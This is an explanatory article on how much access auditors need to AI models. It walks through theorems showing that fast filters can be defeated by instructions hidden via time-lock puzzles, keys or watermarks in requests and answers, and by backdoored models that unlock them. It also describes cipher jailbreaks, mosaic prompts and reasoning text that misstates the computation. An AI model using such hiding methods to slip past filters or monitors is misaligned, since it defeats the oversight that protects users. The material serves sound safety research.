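# Black-box and white-box access in AI safety: can a model be made safe without looking inside it?

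## What do black-box and white-box access mean?

Black-box and white-box access describe how much of an AI system a person can examine. With black-box access, a person can only send the system inputs and see its outputs. With white-box access, they can also read the stored numbers that determine the system's behaviour, follow its calculations as they run, and change either. The terms come from software testing and computer security.

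The distinction between black-box and white-box access matters for AI safety because many protective measures work from outside the model. Companies use filters to screen users' requests and the model's answers. Outside evaluators mostly judge a model by its replies, since the developers of the most capable systems tend to keep the internals private. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes black-box access as typical of most third-party evaluations. Critics argue that such measures cannot be enough without some access to the internals. Judging that argument requires some knowledge of what the internals contain and who is examining them.

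### What a model contains

A large language model is a program that continues text. It splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a long list of numbers. The lists pass through a stack of layers, and each layer calculates an update and adds it to the numbers it received. After the last layer, the program computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. It then samples the next token from these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

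Weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine what each layer computes. They stay the same for every user and question until someone trains the model further. Activations are the intermediate numbers the model computes while it processes a particular text, so a different question produces different activations from the same weights. The model computes the output probabilities last, and an ordinary user sees only the tokens drawn from them.

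Many current models also produce reasoning text, which is a series of steps written before the answer. The model generates this text token by token, just as it generates the answer, so reading it is not the same as looking inside the model, and the written steps may not match the computation. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) gives an example from the company's Claude models. When asked for the cosine of a large number, Claude sometimes wrote as though it had run a calculation, but the researchers found no evidence inside the model that any such calculation had happened.

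People with access to a model's weights and activations have several tools that others lack. One is the gradient, which gives, for each weight or each number that encodes the input, how much a chosen quantity, such as the probability of a harmful answer, would change if that number rose slightly. Developers use gradients to adjust the weights during training, and testers can use them to adjust the input in search of a prompt that makes the model fail. Another tool is fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on new examples. Developers fine-tune models to refuse dangerous requests, and evaluators can fine-tune a model to bring out abilities it does not otherwise show.

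A probe is a small classifier that reads activations to detect a property such as harmful intent. Steering means changing the activations while the model runs, to strengthen or suppress a concept. Both often rely on the idea that a concept corresponds to a direction in activation space. If *h* is the activations at some layer and φ is the concept's direction, then the dot product φ·*h* measures how strongly the concept is present, which is what a simple probe computes. Steering replaces *h* with *h* + αφ, where a positive α strengthens the concept and a negative α suppresses it. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), treats this picture as a useful approximation that holds in some settings and fails in others.

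A probe by itself shows only that information is present in the activations. An intervention can help determine whether the model uses that information. For example, researchers at Anthropic asked Claude for the capital of the state where Dallas is located. They identified an internal step that represented Texas, followed by the link from Texas to Austin. When they replaced the Texas concepts with California ones, the answer changed to Sacramento. The model was evidently identifying the state first and then its capital, which nobody could have established from the answer "Austin" alone.

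### What surrounds the model in use

Companies rarely offer the public a model on its own. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) analyses an arrangement in which a request first goes to an input filter, a separate program that can block it. If the request passes, the model produces an answer, and an output filter checks that answer before the user receives it. Meta's Llama Guard, which classifies content as safe or unsafe, is one such filter, and Microsoft and Nvidia offer their own.

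Developers usually combine filters with other measures, such as training the model to refuse and monitoring its use after release. They call this defence-in-depth, and according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), it is meant to limit the damage if one safeguard fails. It also makes the system harder to examine from outside, because a refusal might come from the input filter, the model or the output filter, and these can look alike to the person who typed the request.

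### The levels of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) sets out the taxonomy that later work builds on. It defines two levels between black-box and white-box access, and adds a separate kind of access, to documentation and data. The techniques in the right-hand column follow the paper's table.

| Access | What the examiner can reach | What the examiner can do |
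|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs and outputs | Run test sets; write attacks by hand; try attacks built on another model; search for attacks without gradients |
| Grey-box | Some internal information as well, such as output probabilities | All of the above, plus attacks guided by output probabilities |
| De facto white-box | Any computation on the model, run indirectly, with no copy of the weights | All of the above, plus attacks guided by gradients, attacks on activations, study of internal mechanisms, and fine-tuning |
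| White-box | The full system, including the weights themselves | All of the above, plus copying the weights |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documentation, deployment details, internal test results | Review methods and data; use the developer's code; design tests that complement the developer's own |

In this literature, an attack is an input that someone designs to make a system fail. Attacks on text models are hard to find with gradients because there is no word halfway between two words. Attacks on activations avoid this problem because activations are numbers that a tester can change by any amount. White-box access to one model can also help people attack another model that they can't look inside. Casper and colleagues note that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 began as gradient-based attacks on a freely available model, which researchers then tried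 on the closed ones.

With de facto white-box access, the examiner runs programs on the developer's machines, for instance through a special interface, and the weights never leave those machines. The examiner can do everything in the white-box row except copy the weights. Outside-the-box access is separate from these levels. Someone with only the documents cannot query the model, so this access complements the other kinds but does not replace them.

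Other researchers draw the boundaries differently. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) classify seeing raw reasoning text and switching off the filters as black-box access, and fine-tuning on one's own data as grey-box. Brundage and colleagues classify reasoning text as grey-box and include training data in white-box access. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), which covers incident investigation, reserves "grey-box" for access to the logs, prompts and tool records of a company that runs someone else's model and cannot see its internals.

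Reasoning text seems best counted as grey-box, because a developer can withhold it and still let evaluators see the model's answers. But definitions of grey-box differ, so "a grey-box evaluation" could mean that the evaluator read log files or that the evaluator retrained the model, and these support very different conclusions. A report that lists what the evaluator could access is more useful than one that only labels the access black-box, grey-box or white-box.

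### One question at every level

Suppose an examiner worries about sycophancy, a model's tendency to pander to its user's views. Casper and colleagues give the example of a user who mentions being conservative or liberal. The examiner asks a model twice whether the minimum wage should rise, once after introducing themselves as a conservative and once as a liberal.

With black-box access, the examiner sees only the model's two answers. If they contradict each other, the examiner has found sycophancy without looking inside the model. If they agree, the examiner can vary the wording, topic and introduction a few thousand times. Consistent agreement would be reassuring, but only about the prompts the examiner thought to try.

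Grey-box access might reveal a bias that isn't visible in the answers. Both replies could begin with "Yes" even if the probability of that word was 95 per cent for one user and 60 per cent for the other (the figures are invented). Someone who saw only the replies would have to repeat the question many times to notice the difference. The reasoning text might also mention the user's politics outright. If it didn't, that would prove little, because such text may not accurately reflect the model's computation.

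An examiner with white-box access can train a probe to tell, from activations alone, which introduction the model has read. Casper and colleagues argue that if no probe can do this, it is stronger evidence against this type of sycophancy than any number of matching answers, because a model cannot adapt to a difference it does not represent. But a capable model probably will represent what a user has just told it, and the examiner would then need steering to test whether that information affects the answer. This would involve suppressing the "conservative" direction and checking whether the answer changes. The examiner could also use gradients to search for the introduction that makes the two answers differ most. With de facto white-box access, the examiner can run the same tests by submitting programs and receiving the results.

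Outside-the-box access might reveal the cause of a problem, though it provides no answers or activations from the model. The developer's files could show that the people who rated answers during training came from a narrow group, or that the developer's own tests had found sycophancy on tax questions and never covered wages. Either finding would help the examiner decide where to look next.

### The safeguard and the auditor

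Arguments about black boxes often confuse safeguards with audits, which Brundage and colleagues define separately in their glossary. A safeguard is a technical measure or process that should prevent an AI system from causing harm. An audit is a structured examination, which for a model means looking for dangerous abilities or hidden behaviour. A safeguard acts on every request, usually within moments, and its cost recurs each time, while an auditor has days or weeks to judge the model as a whole. They are also held to different standards. A filter that misses one harmful request in a hundred may still be well worth running, but an auditor who declares a model free of some dangerous behaviour is wrong if a single prompt brings it out.

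The two jobs can involve different levels of access. Meta has the weights of its own models, yet Llama Guard classifies the text of a conversation without using the activations of the model it protects. Conversely, a company may build a probe into its product while outside auditors, who can only send prompts, cannot examine that probe separately from the rest of the system. A white-box audit can also be worthwhile for a model that the public can only access as a black box, since Casper and colleagues hold that it is still the better way to find problems.

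Results about safeguarding a product therefore do not carry over to auditing a model, or the reverse, without further argument. For example, a proof that text filters can fail does not show that auditors need the model's weights, and an auditor's success with the weights does not improve the product's safeguards.

### The claims in dispute

The case against relying on outside measures alone consists of three claims, and each needs its own evidence.

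Ball and colleagues conclude that external filters cannot guarantee safety. They prove that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some models have harmful prompts that no sufficiently fast filter can distinguish from harmless ones. Filters could still stop most attacks on the models people actually use, because the proof only shows that some models defeat every such filter.

*Black-box tests cannot certify safety.* With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are roughly 10<sup>94</sup> possible twenty-token prompts, and testers can try only a tiny fraction of them. More generally, Casper and colleagues state that a finite number of queries cannot guarantee anything about a black-box system without added assumptions. One reply is that testing was never meant to deliver certainty. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, compare black-box access to crash-testing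 a car, and access to the weights to inspecting every component as well. They consider black-box access the minimum for a meaningful audit because it yields evidence about the system people will use, whereas models with the same training data or the same design can behave quite differently. They also accept that black-box access will not be enough in every context.

The claim that access to internals would supply what is missing is the least settled of the three, and it does not follow from the other two. Methods for looking inside a model also have gaps. Anthropic reported in 2025 that its technique captured only a fraction of the computation, even on short prompts, and that understanding the result for a prompt of tens of words took a few hours of human effort. Barez and colleagues add that identifying a mechanism does not automatically give reliable control over the behaviour it produces.

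The value of deeper access may depend on the task. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained small neural networks to act as auditors and widened their access in stages, from a model's output to its probabilities and then to its layers, starting with the last. More queries and a larger auditing network mattered more than deeper access for measuring how unequally a classifier treats two groups. Deeper access was decisive for catching a developer who passes off the response to one input as the response to another. When the auditors tried to detect lies by four large language models, access to a single layer made a crucial difference, but adding further layers did not. More access did not always help with kinds of lie absent from the auditor's training.

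## Can a filter that screens requests keep a model safe?

When people find a new way to draw harmful answers from a model, its developer can often block the requests with a filter instead of retraining the model. Filters are smaller and quicker than the models they protect, so they need less computing power. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* explains that this difference in power is also a weakness, because the model may work out the meaning of a request when the filter cannot.

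Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026) turned this observation into the theorem outlined above, that some models defeat every fast filter, in *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*, first posted as a preprint in July 2025. The theorem holds as long as a certain kind of mathematical puzzle has no quick solution. The main tool of the proof comes from cryptography, the field in which one of the six authors, Shafi Goldwasser, received the Turing Award.

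### The setup

The theorem concerns a model, a filter and two sources of requests. The model is powerful and unsafe, meaning that some requests lead it to give harmful answers. The filter either rejects a request or passes it on unchanged. Its designers can train it on any data and query the model during training. The finished filter has no access to the model's weights and runs much faster than the model.

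One source, G, is a program that generates ordinary requests. It represents a group of honest users, so the theorem requires the filter to accept its requests with high probability. Without this condition the problem would be trivial, since a filter could stop every harmful request by rejecting everything.

The other source, G′, belongs to an attacker. It takes a harmful request and disguises it as something G might have written. This works only if G's requests vary a great deal, or have high entropy. A source with 1,000 bits of entropy is about as unpredictable as 1,000 coin tosses. The attacker hides a message in choices that an honest user would make roughly at random, so a service that accepted only twenty fixed questions would give the attacker nowhere to hide it.

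The theorem starts from any unsafe model M and any sufficiently varied G. It then asserts that there is an attacker's source G′ and a modified model M′ with these properties:

- Given the disguised version of a harmful request, M′ responds almost exactly as M would respond to the harmful request itself.
- Given an ordinary request from G, M′ almost always responds exactly as M would.
- No filter that takes far fewer steps than M′ can tell requests from G′ and requests from G apart much better than by guessing.

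The filter has to let ordinary requests pass. Because of the last property, a filter that accepts 99 in every 100 ordinary requests must also accept close to 99 in every 100 disguised ones, so it fails to block them.

### Requests that look alike

Two sources are computationally indistinguishable if no program running within a given time limit can tell their outputs apart much better than by guessing. To test a program, someone tosses a coin to choose between G and G′, takes a request from the chosen source and asks the program which source it came from. Guessing would be right half the time, so a program that is right 50.1 per cent of the time is barely better than guessing. If a program within the time limit were right 90 per cent of the time, the sources would be distinguishable.

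*Lecture 18* (Gluch, Marinov and Fitzgerald, 2026), a set of notes for an MIT course, explains how cryptographers distinguish computational indistinguishability from statistical closeness. Statistically close sources produce nearly the same outputs with nearly the same frequencies, so even unlimited time would not help anyone tell them apart. Computationally indistinguishable sources may differ a great deal, provided that finding the difference takes too long. For example, an encrypted letter and a file of random digits look the same without the key, even though only the letter contains a message.

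Unlike requests from G, each request from G′ contains a harmful instruction, which a program with enough time could extract. The proof therefore needs a way to hide the instruction for long enough to get it past the filter, but not so long that the model can't recover it.

### Time-lock puzzles

Rivest, Shamir and Wagner proposed such a method in 1996 as a way to send messages into the future. A time-lock puzzle is quick to make, and anyone can solve it without a password, but only by doing a fixed amount of work. In their version, the work is squaring a number over and over.

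To make a puzzle, the sender multiplies two prime numbers to get *n*, then chooses a starting number *r* and a number of rounds *t*. The solver squares *r*, divides by *n* and keeps the remainder, then repeats this with each new remainder until *t* rounds are done. The final remainder, *r*<sup>2<sup>*t*</sup></sup> mod *n*, is the solution.

Take the primes 11 and 23, so that *n* = 253, with *r* = 3 and *t* = 10. The first two rounds give 9 and 81. The square of 81 is 6,561, which leaves a remainder of 236 after division by 253. The full sequence is

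3 → 9 → 81 → 236 → 36 → 31 → 202 → 71 → 234 → 108 → **26**

and the solution is 26. Each step needs the result of the step before, so ten computers working side by side would finish no sooner than one.

The sender, who knows the primes, has a shortcut. Squaring ten times raises 3 to the power 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024. The sender can calculate (11 − 1) × (23 − 1) = 220, and by Euler's theorem, subtracting 220 from the exponent does not change the remainder. Subtracting it four times from 1,024 leaves 144, so 3<sup>144</sup> also gives 26. Since 144 = 128 + 16, the sender can confirm this by multiplying the seventh result in the sequence above, 71, by the fourth, 36, which gives 2,556, with a remainder of 26.

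That saves only two operations, but the saving grows with the number of rounds. With a billion rounds and an *n* of about 600 digits, the solver has to do a billion squarings one after another, whereas the sender needs a few thousand multiplications. An *n* of that size also keeps the solver from using the shortcut, which requires the prime factors of *n*. It is easy to factor 253 into 11 × 23, but nobody has published a practical way to factor a well-chosen 600-digit number with an ordinary computer.

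Nobody has proved that the solver's work is unavoidable, either. Ball and colleagues assume it is, pointing out that no one has found a faster method in decades. The theorem depends on this assumption in the same way that much everyday cryptography depends on factoring being hard.

### Why a fast filter would break the puzzle

People make many small choices when they write a request, such as which example to give or which of two synonyms to use. G makes these choices with random numbers. The attacker replaces those numbers with a prepared string that only looks random, and G turns it into text by its usual rules. The string contains a time-lock puzzle and a harmful instruction encrypted with the puzzle's solution as the key.

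The modified model M′ recovers the string from the request, does the squarings, decrypts the instruction and answers it. If the request came from an honest user, the same procedure yields a meaningless result that almost never matches a harmful instruction, so M′ almost always answers the request normally.

Suppose someone had a fast filter that rejected 30 per cent of disguised requests but only 1 per cent of ordinary ones (the figures are invented). They could use it to test whether a string was random or contained a puzzle and a hidden instruction. They would turn the string into a request with G's rules, which takes little time, and then run the filter on the request. A random string produces an ordinary request, while a string containing a puzzle and a hidden instruction produces a disguised one, which the filter would be thirty times as likely to reject.

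The filter would thus reveal something about the encrypted part of the string without anyone having done the squarings, which is enough to break the puzzle. Goldreich and Levin showed in 1989 how to turn even a modest ability to recognise this kind of encrypted material into a method for finding the key, which here is the puzzle's solution. In the small example, the filter would provide a way to get from 253 and 3 to 26 without doing ten squarings or knowing the primes. The proof assumes that no such way exists for large numbers, so the filter cannot exist either.

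The contradiction follows from the filter's speed and success rate alone, so better training data or a cleverer design would not help. Parallel hardware would not help much either, since Gluch and colleagues note that the puzzle limits the number of consecutive steps, not the total amount of work. A filter could run thousands of checks at once and still not have time for the squarings.

### When the model holds a key

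In the time-lock version, the filter has all the information it needs, because the request contains both the puzzle and the encrypted instruction, and G's rules are public. It lacks only the computation needed to solve the puzzle. Ball and colleagues also prove versions in which the filter lacks information, and these rule out far more powerful filters.

In one version the attacker and the model share a secret key. The attacker encrypts the harmful instruction with it, hides the result in an ordinary-looking request as before, and the model decrypts it. This requires only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most of cryptography would be impossible without them, so the assumption is considerably weaker than the one about repeated squaring. The result holds against every filter that runs in polynomial time, which includes filters much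 slower than the model itself. (A program runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the key length. Cryptographers treat anything slower as impractical.)

The preprint includes a variant that needs no cryptographic assumption. Ball and colleagues show that an attacker and a model that share enough random digits can use them to disguise a harmful request perfectly. Each set of digits works only once, but no amount of computation would expose the message to a filter without the digits, because every possible message would be equally likely.

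Another version uses public-key encryption, in which anyone can encrypt a message with a published key but only the holder of the matching private key can decrypt it. The model holds the private key, so the attacker can send it encrypted requests without any prior arrangement. The filter can have the public key too, but can't use it to decrypt the requests.

All of these versions require somebody to put a key into the model. The time-lock version is more worrying because the model and the attacker share no secret, so any user could send a disguised request. It still requires a model that looks for hidden puzzles and solves them.

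### Filters that rewrite requests

A filter could also change a request before passing it on. For instance, it might paraphrase every request, which could destroy anything an attacker had hidden in the wording. This looks like a promising defence against the time-lock construction, where the model recovers the hidden string from the exact sequence of tokens.

Ball and colleagues use a different construction, based on watermarks, against filters that rewrite requests. A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern in generated text that someone with the right key can detect. The attacker puts the watermark into an ordinary-looking request, and the modified model gives a harmful answer whenever it detects the pattern. If the watermark survives every change the filter can make, the filter has to reject the request or let the attack succeed. It cannot reject the request without also rejecting ordinary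 ones, because the two look the same without the key.

This result has two main restrictions, and its informal statement gives neither in full. First, the attacker and the model must share a secret key, so the result is related to the secret-key version rather than extending the time-lock one. Second, it covers only edits that some undetectable watermark can survive. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that no existing watermark resists all edits, and that a filter could always delete the text. A filter that replaced each request with a reworded one-line summary might fall outside the theorem, though it would also lose much of what honest users had asked for.

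The watermark also carries less information than an encrypted instruction. In the proof, the attacker uses it as a signal to misbehave, not to specify a particular question.

### The cryptographic findings of late 2026

The theorem rests on assumptions about cryptography, so a breakthrough in code-breaking could undermine it. In November 2026 Anthropic announced an algorithm that could in theory solve some of the puzzles behind modern cryptography. According to *Will AI really defeat cryptography?* (Ben-Sasson, 2026), cryptographers designed these puzzles to withstand quantum computers, and they are not the ones that protect data today. They come from lattice cryptography, whereas the input-filter proof uses repeated squaring, which a large quantum computer could break. Other researchers have built time-lock puzzles from lattices, but Ball and colleagues leave open whether their proof would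 work with them. The algorithm might therefore affect a future version of the theorem, but not the present one.

In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) reported that each company had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. These findings are unrelated to the lattice work and harder to assess, because the companies did not name the algorithms. If the findings included a fast way to factor large numbers, a filter could use the same shortcut as the attacker, and the time-lock proof would fail.

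In *Will AI Break Cryptography This Week?*, Schneier (2026) inferred from the membership of a new expert review group that its members expected results about public-key cryptography more than about shared-key methods. He had no inside knowledge and wrote before either company had published details. If the same holds for the unnamed algorithms, the time-lock and public-key versions are more exposed than the secret-key version. EconoTimes' *Goldwasser Urges Faster Post-Quantum Preparation as AI Advances* (2026) reports that Goldwasser does not think the findings show that current encryption is failing.

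Breaking the assumption would remove a proof that filters can fail, but it would not produce a filter that works. The variant based on shared random digits would still hold.

### Some models, not all models

Gluch and colleagues stress in their lecture notes that the theorem does not cover every model. For any honest model, somebody could build a modified one that answers disguised requests, but the honest model itself may have no such weakness. The proof also defines a language model very broadly, as any program that takes the text so far and returns probabilities for the next token. Nothing suggests that ordinary training would produce a program that searches requests for time-lock puzzles.

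Ball and colleagues admit in the preprint that their model may behave in a contrived way. One of their replies is that an outside body that imposes a filter without seeing the model needs the filter to work for any model. A single counterexample therefore rules out a guarantee. This is a good argument for a regulator that distrusts a developer, or a company that uses a model of unknown origin. It is much weaker for a developer that trained the model itself and wants to reduce misuse.

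They also draw on the history of computer security, where attackers have often exploited flaws that once seemed artificial. In 2016 thieves stole more than 60 million dollars from programs on the Ethereum network through a weakness that experts had regarded as a theoretical curiosity. The example is a good reason not to dismiss the theorem, but it doesn't show how likely this particular flaw is. They also observe that some existing models behave differently in training and in use. This makes hidden modes in general more plausible, but it doesn't show that any model has learned to unlock puzzles.

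In small experiments, Ball and colleagues found that two widely available filters let through a substantial share of known attack prompts, and usually a larger share when the model had to do some work to uncover the request. But an attacker who targets an ordinary model has to include instructions for uncovering the request, and a filter could learn to reject those instructions. In the theorem, the model already contains the unlocking procedure, so the request contains nothing suspicious, and any fast filter must fail.

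The formal statement is also more limited than the informal one. It rules out only filters that take fewer than about *t*<sup>ε</sup> steps, where *t* is the number of squarings and ε is a number between 0 and 1 that the theorem does not specify. If *t* were a trillion and ε were one half, the limit would be about a million steps, so the theorem would not rule out a filter that used a tenth or even a thousandth of the model's computation. If repeated squaring has no shortcut, as cryptographers suspect, ε could be much closer to 1, and the range of filters the theorem doesn't cover would be much smaller.

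Ball and colleagues observe that the largest Llama Guard filter has about 12 billion weights, far fewer than the leading models. The imbalance is real, but the theorem does not describe a fixed ratio between two sizes. The proof therefore does not establish their conclusion that safety must receive at least as many resources as capability. It also does not establish Quanta Magazine's closing suggestion that there will always be a way around any safeguard.

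The hidden message in the time-lock version is also very short, because its length in bits grows only with the logarithm of the key length. For a 2,048-bit key the logarithm is 11, so the message would be a small multiple of 11 bits, enough to select an item from a list of harmful requests but not to spell out a new one. A puzzle with an *n* of 2,048 bits takes up more than 4,000 bits, and English text is commonly estimated to have roughly one bit of unpredictability per character, so an ordinary-looking request would need about 700 words to conceal the puzzle. The secret-key and public-key versions can carry longer messages.

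### Would access to the weights help?

Ball and colleagues conclude that an effective filter needs access to the model's internals and about as much computation as the model uses. They add that government auditors should be able to examine the weights. Whether access to the weights would help a filter depends on what the filter lacks, which differs between versions of the theorem.

| Version | What a fast filter lacks | Do the weights supply it? |
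|---|---|---|
| Time-lock puzzle | Time to do the squarings | No |
| Shared secret key | The key | Yes |
| Public key | The private key | Yes |
| Watermark, against rewriting | The key that reveals the pattern | Yes |

The setup denies the filter access to the weights, but the time-lock version of the proof does not use that restriction. The model holds no secret in this version, and the proof that requests from G and G′ look alike involves only the two sources and the puzzle. A filter with a complete copy of the weights will therefore still fail if it runs fast enough to fall under the theorem. In the small example, the weights might reveal that the model squares numbers ten times and divides by *n*, but they would not reveal that 253 and 3 lead to 26, because that depends on the request.

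A filter with enough computation to do the squarings could open the puzzle and read the instruction. The weights would be useful here, since they would show the filter's designers which calculation to perform. But such a filter would need about as much computation as the model. Gluch and colleagues argue that if developers could build a filter as capable as the model, they could use it in place of the model if they trusted it, and would otherwise have the same safety problem with the filter as with the model. They also suggest that attackers might design requests to fool the filter.

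These objections are reasonable, but they do not prove that a filter cannot keep a model safe. The lecture notes state that the theorem does not exclude a filter as powerful as the model. Such a filter would not necessarily replace the model, because a program that can recognise dangerous requests may not be able to do the model's other work. A developer might also accept double the running cost for the few uses where a mistake would be disastrous.

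An option that takes less computation is to let the model do the squarings and then examine its internal state. In the construction, M′ decrypts the harmful instruction and passes it to the original model M as though a user had typed it, so a simple filter at that point could read the instruction in plain form. This requires access to activations during use, which a probe could provide, and the check happens after the model has started work on the request. The theorem doesn't guarantee that a probe would work against every design, since someone could build a model that kept the decrypted instruction in a less recognisable form. But the proof that fast input filters can be defeated gives no reason to expect a probe to fail.

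For the versions with keys, reading the weights could help a great deal, because the key that the filter lacks is inside the model. Decryption with the right key is quick, so a fast filter that had the key could uncover hidden instructions as easily as the model does. The same applies to the watermark. However, someone would first have to find the key among billions of numbers, and the theorem does not establish how hard that would be.

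People with access to the weights can also change the model, and this works in every version. M′ is an honest model with an unlocking procedure added to it. An auditor who recognised the procedure could have the developer remove it before release. This is the theorem's best support for giving auditors access. If a fast filter can't make up for an untrustworthy model, somebody has to check the model itself, and M′ behaves normally on almost every ordinary request a tester might send.

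Developers can also improve the honest model, M. M′ responds to a disguised request as M would respond to the same request in plain words, so if M refuses to help build a bomb, M′ will refuse the disguised version too. The theorem assumes that the model would give harmful answers and that the filter must block them without help from the model's training. A developer could also add a second filter that checks the answers after the model has done the squarings, but Ball and colleagues prove a separate limit on what that can achieve.

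## Can a filter that checks the answers close the gap?

A filter on the model's answers can block the answer to a harmful request that was disguised to get past an input filter. If someone hides a request for bomb-making instructions in a time-lock puzzle, and the model solves the puzzle and replies in plain English, the output filter can block the reply without solving the puzzle itself. It also has more information than an input filter, because it receives both the request and the answer. Ball and colleagues accept that output filters are trivial to build when harm is easy to recognise.

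Quanta Magazine describes a simpler attack, in which Jaiden Fairoze of Berkeley and his collaborators wrote forbidden requests in a cipher that swaps each letter for another, and told models such as Google Gemini and DeepSeek how to decode them. The filters let the requests through, and the models returned the forbidden information. The cipher hid only the requests, so the attack would have been much easier to catch with a filter that read the answers.

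Existing filters do not make full use of this advantage. Ball and colleagues ran 1,097 known attack prompts through Meta's Llama Guard or Google's ShieldGemma, gave the prompts that got through to models that answer harmful questions, and ran the same filter on the answers. Llama Guard let through 59 to 67 per cent of the answers, depending on the model, and ShieldGemma 83 to 90 per cent. These are not general failure rates, because every prompt had already got past the same filter and some of the answers may have been harmless. Better filters could lower these rates. The theorem on output filters concerns a different problem, harm that no practical filter could recognise.

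### Harm that shows only later

Ball and colleagues give the example of an AI that writes a complex business plan to cut costs and subtly recommends excluding clients with certain characteristics. The plan contains nothing as obviously dangerous as a bomb recipe, and it does harm only when the company follows it.

To cover such cases, they define a harm measure, H, which assigns every possible answer a number, with zero meaning harmless and higher numbers meaning greater harm. They call H the environment's evaluation of the answer. Neither the model nor the filter has access to H while the system is in use, although both may have learned from examples of harmful and harmless answers. Computing H may take far more steps than either could perform, much as it may take years to find out how a business plan affects a company's clients.

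The theorem starts from any model M, any prompt *x* and any harm measure H. If M's answers vary enough and repeated squaring has no shortcut, there is a modified model M′ and a modified harm measure H′ with these properties:

- For every instruction *m* on a list of harmful ones, M′ can write an answer that H′ rates as harmful, roughly in line with how H would rate M's answers to *m*.
- On M's ordinary answers to *x*, H′ and H almost always agree.
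- No practical filter can tell the harmful answers from M's ordinary answers to *x* much better than by guessing, even if the filter does more computation than the model.

### Why a stronger filter also fails

The proof reuses the method for hiding a harmful instruction in a request, but here the model hides *m* in its answer. M′ chooses its tokens using the puzzle and the encrypted *m* instead of the usual random numbers, so the result reads like any other answer to *x*.

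H′ does the unlocking and rates the answer by the harm *m* would have caused. If it finds no hidden instruction, it gives the same rating as H.

In the input-filter theorem, the model had to be able to solve the puzzle, so an equally powerful filter could have solved it too. Here M′ only makes the puzzle, and because it chose the primes, it can use the sender's shortcut. Even for a puzzle with 2<sup>80</sup> squarings, the shortcut takes only a few thousand multiplications. Without the primes, a computer doing a billion squarings a second would need about 38 million years to solve the puzzle, so giving the filter a thousand times the model's computing power would make no practical difference.

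### Which real harms are like this?

The proof constructs H′ specifically to be unreadable. It shows that there is a harm measure for which no practical filter works, but it doesn't show that this is true of discrimination, fraud or any other familiar harm.

Taken literally, H′ describes a model smuggling forbidden text inside an innocent-looking answer for somebody to extract. Nobody could extract anything from a puzzle with 2<sup>80</sup> rounds, so such an answer would be harmful only by definition. But Ball and colleagues note that the proof also works with fewer rounds, though it then rules out only weaker filters. A puzzle that takes a week to solve would defeat a filter that has a few seconds, but a patient recipient could still solve it. They therefore conclude that output filters can fail when they have less computing power than the people who receive the answers.

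This kind of smuggling has two weaknesses that the theorem does not cover. First, the hidden string depends on the exact tokens, so a filter that reworded every answer would probably destroy it. The theorem about rewriting filters covers only those that rewrite requests. Second, in an ordinary deployment, separate software picks each token at random from the model's probabilities. To plant a chosen string, the model would have to make the required token almost certain at nearly every step, and someone with grey-box access to the output probabilities might notice that.

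The business plan resembles H′ much less. Suppose the plan is for an insurer to drop its customers in forty postcodes. A filter that reads only the plan may be unable to determine whether those customers belong mostly to one ethnic group, but with the insurer's customer records it could check in seconds. The obstacle here is missing data rather than cryptography.

A filter for real plans can also be made stricter. It could send every plan that drops customers by location to a human reviewer, which would delay some legitimate plans and catch some discriminatory ones. In the theorem, a stricter filter wouldn't help, because the harmful answers look exactly like the ordinary ones and it would reject both at the same rate.

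### When would looking inside help?

M′ must have the harmful instruction *m* before encrypting it. A probe on the right activations might therefore read *m* while the model is writing, even though no practical filter could extract it from the finished answer. A monitor that recorded the primes could open the puzzle by the same shortcut that M′ used to make it. Access to internals helps here, while extra computation does not. In the time-lock version of the input theorem, extra computation helped, but access to the weights gave a fast filter no advantage.

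This advantage depends on the model's design. Someone could lock the harmful instructions in advance and store only the resulting strings in the weights. The model would then copy a string without representing the instructions it contained, so a probe could not read them. An examiner might still discover that the model was using stored strings in place of random numbers.

The same distinction applies to the insurer's plan. If the model worked out that the forty postcodes were a stand-in for ethnicity and chose them for that reason, its activations might contain evidence that the text does not. But the model may have only found postcodes with many expensive claims, in data that never mentioned ethnicity. The customers would suffer the same harm, but a probe would have no representation of discrimination to detect, so the customer records would be more useful than the weights.

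### Harm that no single answer contains

The argument that filters cannot always judge harm from an answer's meaning is older than these theorems. In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) start with computer programs. Rice's theorem, a result in the theory of computation, implies that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether the program's behaviour has a given property, such as being malicious. A filter that judges code by what it would do therefore cannot always succeed. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not strictly apply to real computers, which have limited memory, but they cite the long struggle to detect viruses as evidence that the problem is hard in practice. A filter could refuse any code it was unable to check, but it would then refuse a lot of useful code.

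Glukhov and colleagues next consider a user who asks a model to encode its reply in a way the user can reverse. They assume that a forbidden text remains forbidden when encoded, since the user can still recover it. For any forbidden text and any permitted text of limited length, some reversible code turns the first into the second. A bread recipe, for example, could stand for instructions to commit tax fraud. A filter without the user's code could not distinguish permitted answers from encoded forbidden ones, so to be consistent it would have to allow every answer or block every answer.

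Glukhov and colleagues concede that their strict impossibility result does not cover filters that read the request together with the answer. The user has to explain the code to the model, and such a filter may find the explanation in the request. Ball and colleagues later showed that an output filter can fail even when it receives both texts and the model and the recipient share no secret. However, their theorem requires a model that secretly builds puzzles, whereas the earlier argument requires only one that follows instructions well.

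A user can also get past a filter without asking for anything that is harmful on its own. Glukhov and colleagues describe "mosaic prompts", in which a user splits a harmful project into parts that each have ordinary uses, asks for each part in a separate conversation and then combines the answers. They compare this to an Isaac Asimov story in which several robots together poison a person by each doing a task that seems innocent.

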